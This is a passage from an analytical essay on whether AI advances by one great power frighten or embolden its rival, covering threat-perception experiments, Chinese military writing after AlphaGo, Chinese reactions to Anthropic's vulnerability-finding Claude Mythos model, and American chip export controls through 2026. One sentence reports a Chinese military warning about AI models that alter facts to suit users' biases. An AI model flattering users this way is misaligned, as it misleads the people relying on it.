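Earlier experiments also produced conflicting results on the effect of power. Pomeroy mentions one by David Rousseau and Rocio Garcia-Retamero in which people on the stronger side saw less military threat, and another by Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks in which the military balance did not affect support for aggression.

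Pomeroy also draws on a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, including officials, legislators and military officers. Those who thought Russia had grown stronger were more likely to call the United States a threat, worried more about NATO and saw Ukraine as more hostile. The pattern held after controlling for membership of the ruling party. It could still reflect official rhetoric, since loyal respondents might accept claims both that Russia is strong and that it is in danger. In a separate experiment on Americans, though, people who read that their country's power had risen over the past ten years saw more threats than people who read that it had declined.

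Pomeroy also analysed 300 volumes of American diplomatic records from the Cold War, about 142 million words. A computer model placed each word according to the words that usually appear near it. Words for American strength lay closer to terms for a Soviet, Chinese or Viet Cong threat than words for American weakness did. When Pomeroy blended in words such as "feel" and "instinct", the difference shrank, which he takes as a sign that intuition links power with threat. But the pattern may partly reflect the kind of document officials were writing, since words such as "strong" and "capability" are common in military assessments, which routinely list dangers.

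If the effect is real, a leap could frighten the state that makes it as well as the state that falls behind. A state that expected its lead to make it feel safer might keep seeing threats and building, which would look like greed to other states.

The speed of a leap may matter too. In another of Pomeroy's experiments, Americans who had to answer quickly about a future crisis over Taiwan were more likely to see China as aggressive and a serious threat. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer go further in *Shooting from the Hip*, arguing that the deterrence model is itself a gut reaction. They draw on a time-pressure experiment, a survey of thinking styles, Cold War documents and a study of Ronald Reagan. In their account, hasty judgement favours standing firm and retaliating, while careful thought more often leads to diplomacy. The instinct may have evolved because it often worked, so it could still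 be right about a particular rival. But their account suggests that officials rushing to respond to surprising news will find the deterrence model persuasive before they have much evidence for it.

Fear of a rising rival does not always need a psychological explanation. Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) tested Powell's commitment problem in laboratory games and found that it sharply increased conflict. When power was shifting, it made no significant difference whether the players also had private information, as Powell's argument implies.

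### From survey respondents to cabinets

Leaders usually judge a rival with the help of advisers. Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues (2025), in *Diplomacy by Committee*, compared groups with individuals in a large experiment. Groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve and revised them less when new information arrived. A pause that sets a state back might therefore sway a cabinet less than it would sway one careful individual. The higher starting estimates do not favour either the spiral or the deterrence model, because a state may stand firm out of fear or greed. Three earlier group experiments by Kertzer and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making*, found that groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish choices, and that more diverse groups were no less prone to them.

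Political scientists have long worried that students and members of the public reason differently from leaders. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of treatments tested on both political elites and the public, and concluded that scholars exaggerate the difference. The think-tank staff in Powers and Strange's study also answered much as the public did. In a 2018 experiment, members of the Israeli parliament differed in how far they believed costly signals, but their general outlook on foreign policy explained these differences better than their political or military experience did.

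These results make experiments on ordinary people harder to dismiss, but they do not cover every kind of decision-maker. Yoder and Haynes cite research in which undergraduates and military officers made different choices and gathered information differently. They think experienced policymakers might play their game more rationally than students, in which case reassurance would work better between governments than it did in the Purdue experiment.

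Using imaginary scenarios seems to distort results less than one might expect. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, reran several well-known experiments and found that results changed little when people knew the situation was hypothetical. However, adding detail weakened the effects, and naming real countries altered the results in some situations. When a real rival makes a technological leap, officials receive a great deal of detail about a country they already have views on, so effects as small as a quarter of a point might disappear.

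None of these experiments used a foreign advance in AI as its treatment. Pomeroy's nuclear scenario comes closest, but it specified how likely the neighbour was to attack and whether a strike would work, which officials facing an AI leap do not know. The scenario also made clear that a government was building a weapon, while an AI model may come from a company and have mostly civilian uses.

Knowing exactly what each official believes would not be enough to predict what a government decides. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) studied 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents became more likely to choose confrontation as hawks came to dominate the discussion, even after allowing for the president's own views. Advisers may also keep some opinions to themselves. In *Under Pressure*,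 Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed nearly 500 American foreign policy and national security professionals and found a wide range of views on China. But about a quarter reported professional pressure, and many described a drift towards tougher positions that they called "hawkflation". An adviser who thinks China is frightened might say so in a confidential survey but say something else in a meeting.

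## How China has reacted to American AI advances

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game that began in China. Although AlphaGo was not a weapon, Chinese officers looked for military lessons in the match, and the defence journal *China Military Science* printed a summary of a workshop about it. Researchers have since studied what the Chinese armed forces published before and after the match, which makes AlphaGo the best-studied case of one state reacting to another's advance in AI. Most of this evidence concerns what people wrote rather than weapons or money.

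### AlphaGo as a shock

In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 Columbia University dissertation, Xiao used more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to estimate how much the match increased writing about military AI. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, might have been publishing more on every subject, so Xiao used the synthetic control method instead of a simple count. This method combines other data series that the event should not have affected, weighting them so that the mix follows the same path as the real series before the event. The later path of the mix estimates what would have happened without the event.

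In an invented example, military journals published 100 articles a year on AI before the match, 80 on radar and 130 on drones. An average weighted 60 per cent to radar and 40 per cent to drones also comes to 100. If radar articles later rise to 90 and drone articles to 150, the weighted average rises to 114. If AI articles rise to 180 over the same period, the method's estimate of the match's effect is the difference, 66 articles a year.

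Xiao reports a significant increase in PLA publications on military AI after the AlphaGo match, which he calls a "Sputnik moment" for China. The method can't separate the match's effect from that of other events that increased officers' interest in AI at about the same time, but not their interest in the comparison subjects. For example, the White House published two papers on AI strategy in October 2016, and machine learning was attracting researchers worldwide.

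AlphaGo also showed that the technique worked, much as Hiroshima had shown Soviet leaders that an atomic bomb would work. Chinese officers would have wanted to write about a program that could master a game of strategy even if a friendly country had made it. Researchers could try to separate fear of a rival from interest in the technology by checking whether Chinese breakthroughs, such as the release of DeepSeek R1 in early 2025, produced a similar burst of military articles.

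Xiao also found that Chinese military writers interpreted the match as a signal of American power in AI. DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns it. The inference was reasonable, since a government can often buy or requisition what its companies make, but nobody in Washington had sent the signal. American officials in 2016 had even less reason to think of reassuring China than leaders in the spiral model, who know that they have armed. The officials had only seen a company win a board game.

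### The Third Offset and the wish to catch up

The Pentagon had given Chinese strategists a more direct reason to worry. In late 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched a plan, later known as the Third Offset, to preserve America's military lead through new technology. The name referred to two earlier efforts to offset larger Soviet forces, with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and precision weapons in the 1970s. Many Chinese strategists concluded that the United States meant to use AI to keep its advantage over China and Russia. Preserving that lead was the plan's declared purpose, so they had not mistaken a defensive policy for a hostile one.

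*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng, 2025) traces the discussion through all 140 articles from 1988 to 2022 in China's largest academic database that have both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. Most of the writers worked for military institutes, universities or companies. The earliest article, on computer systems to help commanders make decisions, already pointed to rapid American progress and urged China to have "some sense of urgency". Few others wrote on the subject until 2015, when the number of articles began to climb.

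The increase therefore began before AlphaGo, which suggests that the match strengthened an interest the Third Offset had already helped create. But even in the busiest years, the database had no more than about 25 such articles, so a few enthusiastic officers could have produced much of the increase.

The writers were plainly anxious about falling behind. Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the Americans were trying to widen the gap and that "being backward means being under the control of others". Hu Xiaofeng, of the PLA National Defence University, cited both AlphaGo and Deep Green, a Pentagon project on computer-aided command. He thought China could gradually catch up in older military technology by buying equipment, but he feared that a country that fell behind in AI might never recover, because a war might not leave it time. His fear matches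 Van Evera's point about cumulative gains. Yet Hu also warned against being "eager for quick success".

Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, and its name appears more often than the names of all other countries combined. Much of this attention was admiring. Zeng finds that Chinese writers treated American ideas and programmes as examples to copy, and wrote about catching up far more than about overtaking. Some thought China was also behind Israel and Russia in practical uses of AI. Neither the spiral model nor the deterrence model does much to explain why a state would copy a rival because it thinks the rival is good at something.

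Searching titles for "intelligent" and "military" will mostly find papers by people who already think the subject is important. Many of them also stood to benefit from a sense of urgency. Wang worked for a company that supplies military electronics. An army research fund helped pay for the most cited article in the collection, a study of AlphaGo's technical principles and military uses by Hu and two colleagues. The Air Force's forecasts during the missile gap had a similar weakness.

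A few Chinese writers objected. In 2022, Li Hao and Du Yanbo criticised colleagues who built military theories on a vague understanding of AI and a lively imagination, and predicted that hasty adoption would bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Zeng found little support for them in the other articles, but this may be because sceptics seldom write articles about military AI.

### The national plan of July 2017

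In July 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan called for AI in military command, war-gaming and defence equipment, and made cooperation between military and civilian developers one of its six main tasks. AlphaGo was only one of several events that preceded the plan, so the date alone does not show that China was responding to it.

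| Date | In the United States, or by an American firm | In China |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Hagel launches the Third Offset | |
| May 2015 | | Defence white paper notes the growing sophistication of smart and unmanned weapons |
| July 2015 | | State Council's "Internet Plus" guidelines include AI among their priorities |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | |
| October 2016 | White House publishes two AI strategy papers | |
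| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats the Chinese champion Ke Jie | |
| July 2017 | | State Council issues the national AI plan |
| October 2017 | | Xi Jinping tells the armed forces to speed up their adoption of AI |

Chinese officials were already promoting AI before AlphaGo's victory over Lee, so the match did not start the policy. It may well have raised AI from one priority among many to the subject of a national plan. The White House papers are another possible cause of the plan. According to Zeng, many Chinese strategists took them as a sign that Washington was about to make AI a national strategy, and some foreign analysts found that the Chinese plan resembled them in its aims and many of its detailed recommendations.

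The plan came sixteen months after the match with Lee and nine months after the White House papers. Earlier drafts and budgets could show which event changed officials' minds, as dated decrees do for the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Without those records, it remains possible that officials already wanted such a plan and used either event to argue for it.

The 2030 target shows that China is ambitious, but this kind of ambition doesn't make it a greedy state. Governments often want their industries to lead the world, and a state can become the largest maker of AI without taking anything by force. The military parts of the plan are harder to interpret. Better command systems help an army whether it is defending its own territory or planning to seize someone else's, so an observer would need to know what the systems were for.

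### Momentum inside the armed forces

*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that Chinese military doctrine describes modernisation in three overlapping stages: mechanisation, the use of information technology, and "intelligentisation", the PLA's word for building AI into its weapons and command systems. Once leaders have adopted a sequence like this, officers have a reason to write about the next stage and ask for money for it, whatever American companies are doing.

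The Chinese armed forces' official newspaper published 967 articles on AI in 2018 and 2,513 in 2025. Lim (2026) obtained these figures for *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* by searching more than 145,000 articles for keywords. Over the same period, the number of articles insisting that a human commander must have the final say over operations that use AI grew from 45 to 153. This was a 3.4-fold increase, slightly faster than the 2.6-fold increase in articles on AI.

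Lim argues that the PLA is interested in AI partly because Xi distrusts his generals and hopes machines can partly make up for them. In January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the armed forces with substantial operational experience. By then, five of the six members Xi had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 were gone. If Lim is right, this distrust would push China towards military AI even if the United States had none. But the newspaper articles are not enough to confirm Xi's motive, and China could have wanted the technology because of both Xi's distrust and American advances.

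Chinese writers also say that technology forces armies to change. PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), an October article on the development of military AI, opens with Friedrich Engels's claim that technical advances change how armies fight almost by compulsion, and often against their commanders' will. An officer who believes this will want AI without first judging whether the United States is acting out of fear or greed.

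China still measures its success against American power. In a review of Chinese military publications and statements up to mid-2025, RAND (2026) describes AI as central to the PLA's efforts to match or surpass the American armed forces by the middle of the century. Matching them could satisfy a state that only wanted safety, so the aim of surpassing them suggests a further ambition, although a frightened state might also want a margin if it thought that attack had the advantage over defence. In late July 2026, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that the armed forces should gradually build an "intelligent military system". Varma (2026), in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, reports that Xi presented combat capability as the test of modernisation and linked it to China's sovereignty, security and development.

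The same mixture appears in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, thinks Chinese policy pursues both practical applications and frontier research, although American commentators sometimes describe Beijing as interested mainly in applications. In this account, the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products. Widespread use earns money and political support, and frontier research is supposed to make China self-reliant and eventually give it AGI as a "sovereign capability". A state might want such independence because it fears being cut off, or because it would then be freer to act against others' wishes.

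PLA publications do not treat speed as the only thing that matters in AI. Liu (2026) reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the armed forces' newspaper warned in June 2026 about models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. A military too frightened to tolerate any delay would probably publish fewer such warnings.

### Reactions to Claude Mythos

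On 7 April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and shared it with selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to strengthen their defences. No Chinese company was among them. Unlike AlphaGo, Mythos had an obvious hostile use, and Chinese networks ran much of the same software in which it had found flaws.

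The first Chinese reactions were mixed rather than uniformly fearful. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, which collects and translates several of them, describes the mood in the technology press as slightly grudging respect. A writer for GeekPark, a site for entrepreneurs, defended Anthropic's decision to withhold the model. Its sister publication Founder Park suspected a business motive, writing that "collecting protection money makes money too". Another commentator examined the high price for clues about Anthropic's plans to go public.

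China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC were more alarmed. They pointed out that members of Project Glasswing could find and repair flaws in widely used software before Chinese firms knew about them. Banks, hospitals and energy companies in China would stay exposed for longer, and the gap between the two countries' security industries might widen. This argument doesn't depend on American intentions, because criminals might find the same flaws even if the United States never attacked.

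By June, some were calling for a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, compared it to a "cyber nuclear weapon" that "cannot be held solely in the hands of others". Shen (2026) reports in *Mutually assured disruption?* that Zhou wanted a Chinese version to give the country a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability". Zhou's company would be an obvious candidate to build or sell such a system. Washington would also struggle to tell whether Beijing wanted it for defence, deterrence or attack, because the same tool can find flaws for engineers to repair or for hackers to exploit.

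That month, Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank with links to the Ministry of State Security, described Mythos as both a danger and an opportunity. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li 2026), he accused Anthropic of creating an exclusive club that included the American and British governments. If China were cut off from advanced models, chips and technical standards, he wrote, its security would face "grave threats". He also called the moment a "critical window of opportunity" for China to improve its AI governance and display the strengths of its institutions. This differs from the kind of opportunity the deterrence model describes, because it relies on China's appeal to other countries rather than on American weakness.

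Chinese officials were privately anxious too, according to a Bloomberg report in early August. Stan (2026) writes in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that they feared someone could turn Mythos into an offensive cyber weapon. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI丨中國憂Mythos等模型或被用作進攻性武器*, relaying the same report, adds that officials asked why Anthropic denied China access for ordinary purposes. They planned no immediate action against American AI companies, but were preparing sanctions and other measures in case Washington acted against Chinese ones. They also wanted a friendly atmosphere for Xi's planned visit to the United States in September. This restraint doesn't fit a simple spiral model, although it may have reflected the timing of the visit more than any lasting calm.

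In September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, expressed this worry publicly in an article in the journal of China's internet regulator. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries that includes the United States, had issued a similar warning in June. Since intelligence agencies on both sides consider the technology dangerous, their fear is unlikely to come only from misreading each other.

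Chen listed the cyber threat second, after the danger that hostile forces could use AI to spread political rumours and undermine the Communist Party's rule. That first danger does not depend much on who leads in AI, because cheap models can already produce propaganda. Even if every American laboratory stopped work, an important part of Beijing's stated anxiety would remain.

Later American models have strengthened the Chinese argument for self-reliance. In July, the Gartner consultants Zhao, Chen and Yu told Chinese companies that an American export-control order had forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and advised them not to depend on any single model (*第一时间解读:Anthropic Claude Fable 5与Mythos 5模型暂停服务*, 2026). Such an order makes it easier to believe that the American state controls what its companies develop. Some Chinese observers still distinguish the companies from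 the state. ChinaTalk found that several outlets had become more sympathetic to Anthropic after its dispute with the American Department of War.

Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in a way that could not reassure Beijing. It gave access to American firms and, according to Li, to the American government. A peaceful United States and an aggressive one would both have wanted to protect their own networks first, so China could learn little about American aims from the arrangement. Washington itself had not held back, so the episode is also no evidence of whether China would slow down or speed up if Washington did.

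### Fear, ambition and profit

The published record contains plenty of fear, but the people who express it often express ambition too. Chen's article, translated in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), calls AI a new arena for rivalry between great powers and quotes Xi on "seizing the initiative in global scientific and technological competition". Chen presents strong security as a way to help the industry grow. Khrushchev's motives in Cuba were similarly mixed. The Chinese documents are harder to interpret than internal papers because they are public statements.

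China's wish to catch up is weak evidence of fear partly because a security seeker and a greedy state would both want to catch up. The same was true of Stalin's order to speed up work on a Soviet atomic bomb after Hiroshima. A greedy state would also have good reason to describe its aims modestly until it was stronger.

China's conduct might better distinguish fear from greed. Martin mentions leaked documents that appeared to show a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in neighbouring countries. Chen's article warned of attacks on China's infrastructure but did not discuss China's own offensive operations. If the documents are genuine, some Chinese agencies have aims beyond protecting their own networks. But states that fear war also rehearse attacks, as both superpowers did in the Cold War, so the documents would not establish that China is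 a greedy state. The evidence is compatible with an insecure greedy state, which would fear Mythos and want an equivalent to use against others.

Commercial motives explain much of the activity that outsiders might attribute to fear or greed. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* examined 338 organisations that had won AI-related military contracts. Nearly three quarters were firms that reported no state ownership, and they won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Two thirds of these firms had started since 2010. Their websites often advertise technology for both civilian and military customers, which suggests that they see defence as one more market. Lee, in *Overtaking on the Curve*, also gives China's civilian sector the leading role in developing defence AI.

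Civilian goals also dominate China's current national strategy for spreading AI. Cowhig lists six areas in the "AI Plus" programme, which the State Council set out in 2025: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. Defence isn't one of them. Secret documents may well contain military plans, and some of the civilian work will have military uses, but a government with these goals would fund a great deal of AI research even without American rivals.

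Competition between firms can also feel like an arms race to the people who work in them. In September 2026, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, wrote that slowing his own work would achieve nothing because other companies would continue. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he concluded in the post, which is translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). Liu worried about his career and feared that AI would soon do his job as well as he could. He also did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make advanced AI cheap and open to everyone. His reasoning resembles that of a state in a security dilemma, but his competitors included other Chinese companies.

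Such companies were working towards something like Mythos before officials publicly asked for it. In June, Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, predicted that China would have a comparable model by the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. He made this confident forecast only two months after Anthropic's announcement, which suggests that most of the necessary work was already under way. Mythos may have given Chinese laboratories a target and more government attention, much as Bravo encouraged Soviet physicists, but it could hardly have started their programmes.

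### More articles, or more weapons?

Each type of publication is evidence about a different group of people. The articles that Zeng studied show what officers and engineers were willing to argue under their own names. Articles in the armed forces' newspaper appear only with official approval, so Lim treats them as evidence of the institution's position rather than officers' private beliefs. Chen's article shows what the head of the security ministry wanted other officials, and perhaps foreigners, to hear. He had reason to stress threats that his ministry would handle. Bloomberg's account of officials' private fears came from unnamed people familiar with the matter. They may have been less bound by the official line, but with a summit weeks away, they may also have wanted Washington to hear their account.

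None of these sources records what Xi and his closest colleagues said to one another after AlphaGo or Mythos. Historians have government records for the dreadnought race and Star Wars. Comparable Chinese records might show that leaders were more frightened than they admitted in public. They might also show that leaders cared mostly about economic growth and left the warnings to the security agencies.

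A rise in the number of military articles is also a poor measure of growth in military power. Articles are easy to produce, and an officer can write one to win promotion or a research grant, while a usable weapon requires data, chips, testing and commanders willing to rely on it. Several writers in Zeng's collection complained that AI was advancing quickly in Chinese society but "relatively lagging behind" in the armed forces, and that its use in military training was weak.

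If journals double their output on AI while the armed forces buy nothing new, Xiao's method will correctly detect a reaction, but a neighbour will be no less safe. Conversely, a government that took a leap very seriously might classify its work, and the number of published articles could then fall as the programme grew. The United States and Britain restricted publication on nuclear fission during the Second World War, and the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov took the resulting silence as a sign that they were working on a bomb.

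Military contracts would be a better measure. Researchers could compare the number and value of Chinese tenders for AI-based cyber tools in the months before and after April 2026, with tenders for unrelated equipment as a control. If only the AI tenders rose, that would suggest that Mythos changed what the armed forces bought. Researchers still would not know whether the armed forces bought the tools out of fear, and the most sensitive purchases would probably never appear in public tenders.

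## How the United States has reacted to Chinese AI advances

The American government has reacted to Chinese AI with regulations, which have exact dates, thresholds and official reasons, whereas most of the evidence on how China has reacted to American AI consists of articles. It issued the most important of these regulations on 7 October 2022, before any single Chinese AI system had caused alarm in Washington. Officials were responding to years of steady progress and to China's declared aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. DeepSeek's R1 model, by contrast, came as a shock in January 2025, much as AlphaGo had in China.

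### The controls of October 2022

The controls required companies to get an American government licence before selling China the most powerful AI chips, parts for its supercomputers, or equipment for making advanced chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, set out the thresholds in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The equipment rules covered factories in China that made logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better, working memory of 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. The bureau would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories and judge foreign-owned ones case by case. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories develop or produce chips.

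The official reason for the export controls was military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), states that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. It also cites an intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. The bureau had previously focused on blocking sales to military customers, but China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which combines civilian and military industry, made it harder to tell which purchases were for weapons.

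Three weeks earlier, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan had described a broader aim. He said the United States used to think it enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but in advanced chips it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). Yet he also called the administration's approach a "high fence around a small yard", which *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) explains as cutting off only advanced technology with military relevance and letting other trade continue.

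Many observers thought the rules were too broad to be called a "small yard". *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) quotes one analyst who said Chinese companies were "going back to the Stone Age" and another who thought the economic damage would far exceed Washington's military concerns. A semiconductor expert said that five years earlier he would have called such rules an act of war. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo replied that the United States was not seeking to decouple from China, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen denied that it wanted to stifle China's modernisation.

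Both sides were partly right, because the same chips can train a military model and a shopping assistant. Even a purely military restriction would have hurt the Chinese economy. But a government that wants the largest possible lead also has a reason to slow its rival's commercial industry. Chinese officials who took Sullivan at his word could feel threatened without misreading American intentions. If this was a spiral, it may have been closer to Van Evera's tragic kind than to one caused by a blunder.

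### When any company might supply the army

Kot's master's thesis at Oxford offers an explanation for the breadth of the controls. Kot argues that distinguishability, which most writers treat as a property of the technology, also depends on the country that owns the technology. If a government can direct private companies and its army shares suppliers with civilian industry, foreigners cannot be sure that a chip sold to a bank will stay there.

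Washington has not always tried to separate China's civilian and military buyers. After China entered the Korean War, the United States embargoed almost all trade with it until 1971. In the 1980s, it wanted a stronger China to balance the Soviet Union and even sold it military equipment. The distinction became important after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, when Washington stopped arms sales but American companies still wanted Chinese customers. Rules introduced in 1996 required a licence to sell China computers above a certain power, and the threshold was 3.5 times as high for civilian buyers as for military ones. As late as 2020, almost 98 per cent of the $22.6 billion in American exports of controlled dual-use goods to China were shipped without a licence.

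As Xi Jinping tightened the party's control over companies and promoted military-civil fusion, American officials came to doubt that they could tell civilian buyers from military ones. They first added many more names to the Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. In 2022, they turned to restrictions on China as a whole. Kot classified the Chinese entries on the list by the reason officials gave for adding them.

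| Reason for listing | May 2019 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Military use in China | 132 | 712 |
| Diverting goods to Russia | 2 | 132 |
| Diverting goods elsewhere | 48 | 139 |
| Human rights abuses | 0 | 76 |
| Total | 182 | 1,059 |

Military use accounts for two thirds of the additions, which supports Kot's argument, but it accounted for an even larger share of the list in 2019. Excluding the Russian cases, most of which probably reflect the war in Ukraine, listings for other reasons grew 4.5-fold, not far behind the 5.4-fold growth in military listings. That pattern would also appear if Washington had become more willing to punish Chinese companies for any reason. The official reasons can also mislead. The government listed Huawei, China's largest telecommunications company, in May 2019, mainly citing violations of sanctions on Iran, but it also wanted leverage in trade talks.

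Kot acknowledges the rival explanation that hostility causes both the controls and the belief that Chinese companies cannot be trusted. During the Korean War embargo, for example, Washington refused to distinguish between Chinese buyers because it already saw China as an enemy. The best test would compare two periods of equal hostility in which Chinese companies had different ties to the army, but Kot doubts that such periods exist. The thesis covers only one pair of countries and does not examine how Beijing sees American technology companies. Chinese strategists have closely studied the Pentagon's ties to commercial industry, so they may have the same difficulty judging American companies.

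### Acting before the leverage fades

Kot explains the breadth of the controls, while Xiao focuses on their timing in the second paper of his dissertation. He uses a game-theoretic model to argue that states often impose sanctions when their leverage is about to fade, rather than when it is strongest. In his account, the United States restricted chips because China was approaching technological independence.

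A hypothetical example shows why a government might wait and then act suddenly. Suppose that export controls would do 100 units of damage to China if the United States imposed them today, and that each further year of sales is worth 20 to the United States. If Chinese industry is improving slowly, the damage might fall to 95 next year, so waiting gains 20 and gives up only 5. If new Chinese factories are about to reduce the damage to 60, waiting still gains 20 but gives up 40, so it is better to act now. This reasoning resembles Powell's commitment problem, and it implies that China's efforts to protect itself from American pressure could have helped cause that pressure.

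However, China does not seem to have been close to independence in chips in 2022. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, a legal article on the controls, notes that China made no chips of equivalent quality. Three years later, an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks still predicted that American leverage over chips would outlast Chinese leverage over rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) also described the controls as a decision to damage China now instead of saving leverage for later. But it thought the decision rested on a belief that China could not develop its own equivalents, which is nearly the opposite of Xiao's premise.

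Xiao could still be right if officials expected faster Chinese progress than occurred. Their internal forecasts would show whether they did, much as the CIA's forecasts showed how officials misjudged the missile gap. If Kot is right, China could have narrowed the controls by separating its technology companies from its army. That separation would have made little difference if, as Xiao argues, Washington was responding to how capable those companies were becoming.

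### Four years of moves and counter-moves

Beijing responded with restrictions of its own and tried harder to do without American technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), China limited exports of gallium, germanium and rare-earth magnets, which manufacturers elsewhere need, and used competition law against American chip companies. It had been trying to build a complete chip industry since at least 2014, when it set a goal of leading the world by 2030.

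Washington then spent three years closing gaps in its export controls. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had responded to the 2022 thresholds by designing chips for China that fell just below them. For the H800, it cut the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The bureau restricted the H800 in 2023, and Nvidia designed the weaker H20. Since 2025, the United States has both tightened and loosened its controls.

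| Date | American step | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Controls extended to the H800 and similar chips | Tighter |
| 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | Tighter |
| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
| Spring 2025 | Nvidia must seek a licence to sell the H20 | Tighter |
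| May 2025 | Government abandons the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| August 2025 | Government approves H20 sales | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips going to companies in five other countries | Tighter |

The sharpest exchange came in the autumn of 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions to affiliates of companies on the Entity List. Ten days later, Beijing announced new licensing requirements for rare earths. After emergency talks, each side suspended its measures for a year. The bureau's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the American suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless the government extended it. Earlier in 2025, Washington had dropped licence requirements for chip-design software after Beijing agreed to resume licensing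 magnets. In his March 2025 dissertation, Xiao wrote that China had so far refrained from using its leverage over manufacturing, but by the end of the year it had used some of it and won concessions.

The American government also charged for loosening its controls. It approved sales of the H20 on condition that it received 15 per cent of the proceeds. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect the following month. The new rule caps shipments of each chip to China at half the number shipped to American customers, and exporters must show that Chinese orders will not delay American ones.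 Exporters must also screen out military users, so Washington had partly returned to the distinction between civilian and military users that Kot thought it had abandoned. Kot gives no reason to think that Chinese companies had become more independent of the army in the meantime. Trade bargaining and Nvidia's interest in the Chinese market explain the change better.

In November 2026, the United States tightened its chip export rules again. Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced chips could still rent time on them abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the administration was divided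 over chip sales and announced the rule in the same week as the visit. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry asked the United States to return to talks and threatened countermeasures only if it persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

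### DeepSeek as a Sputnik moment

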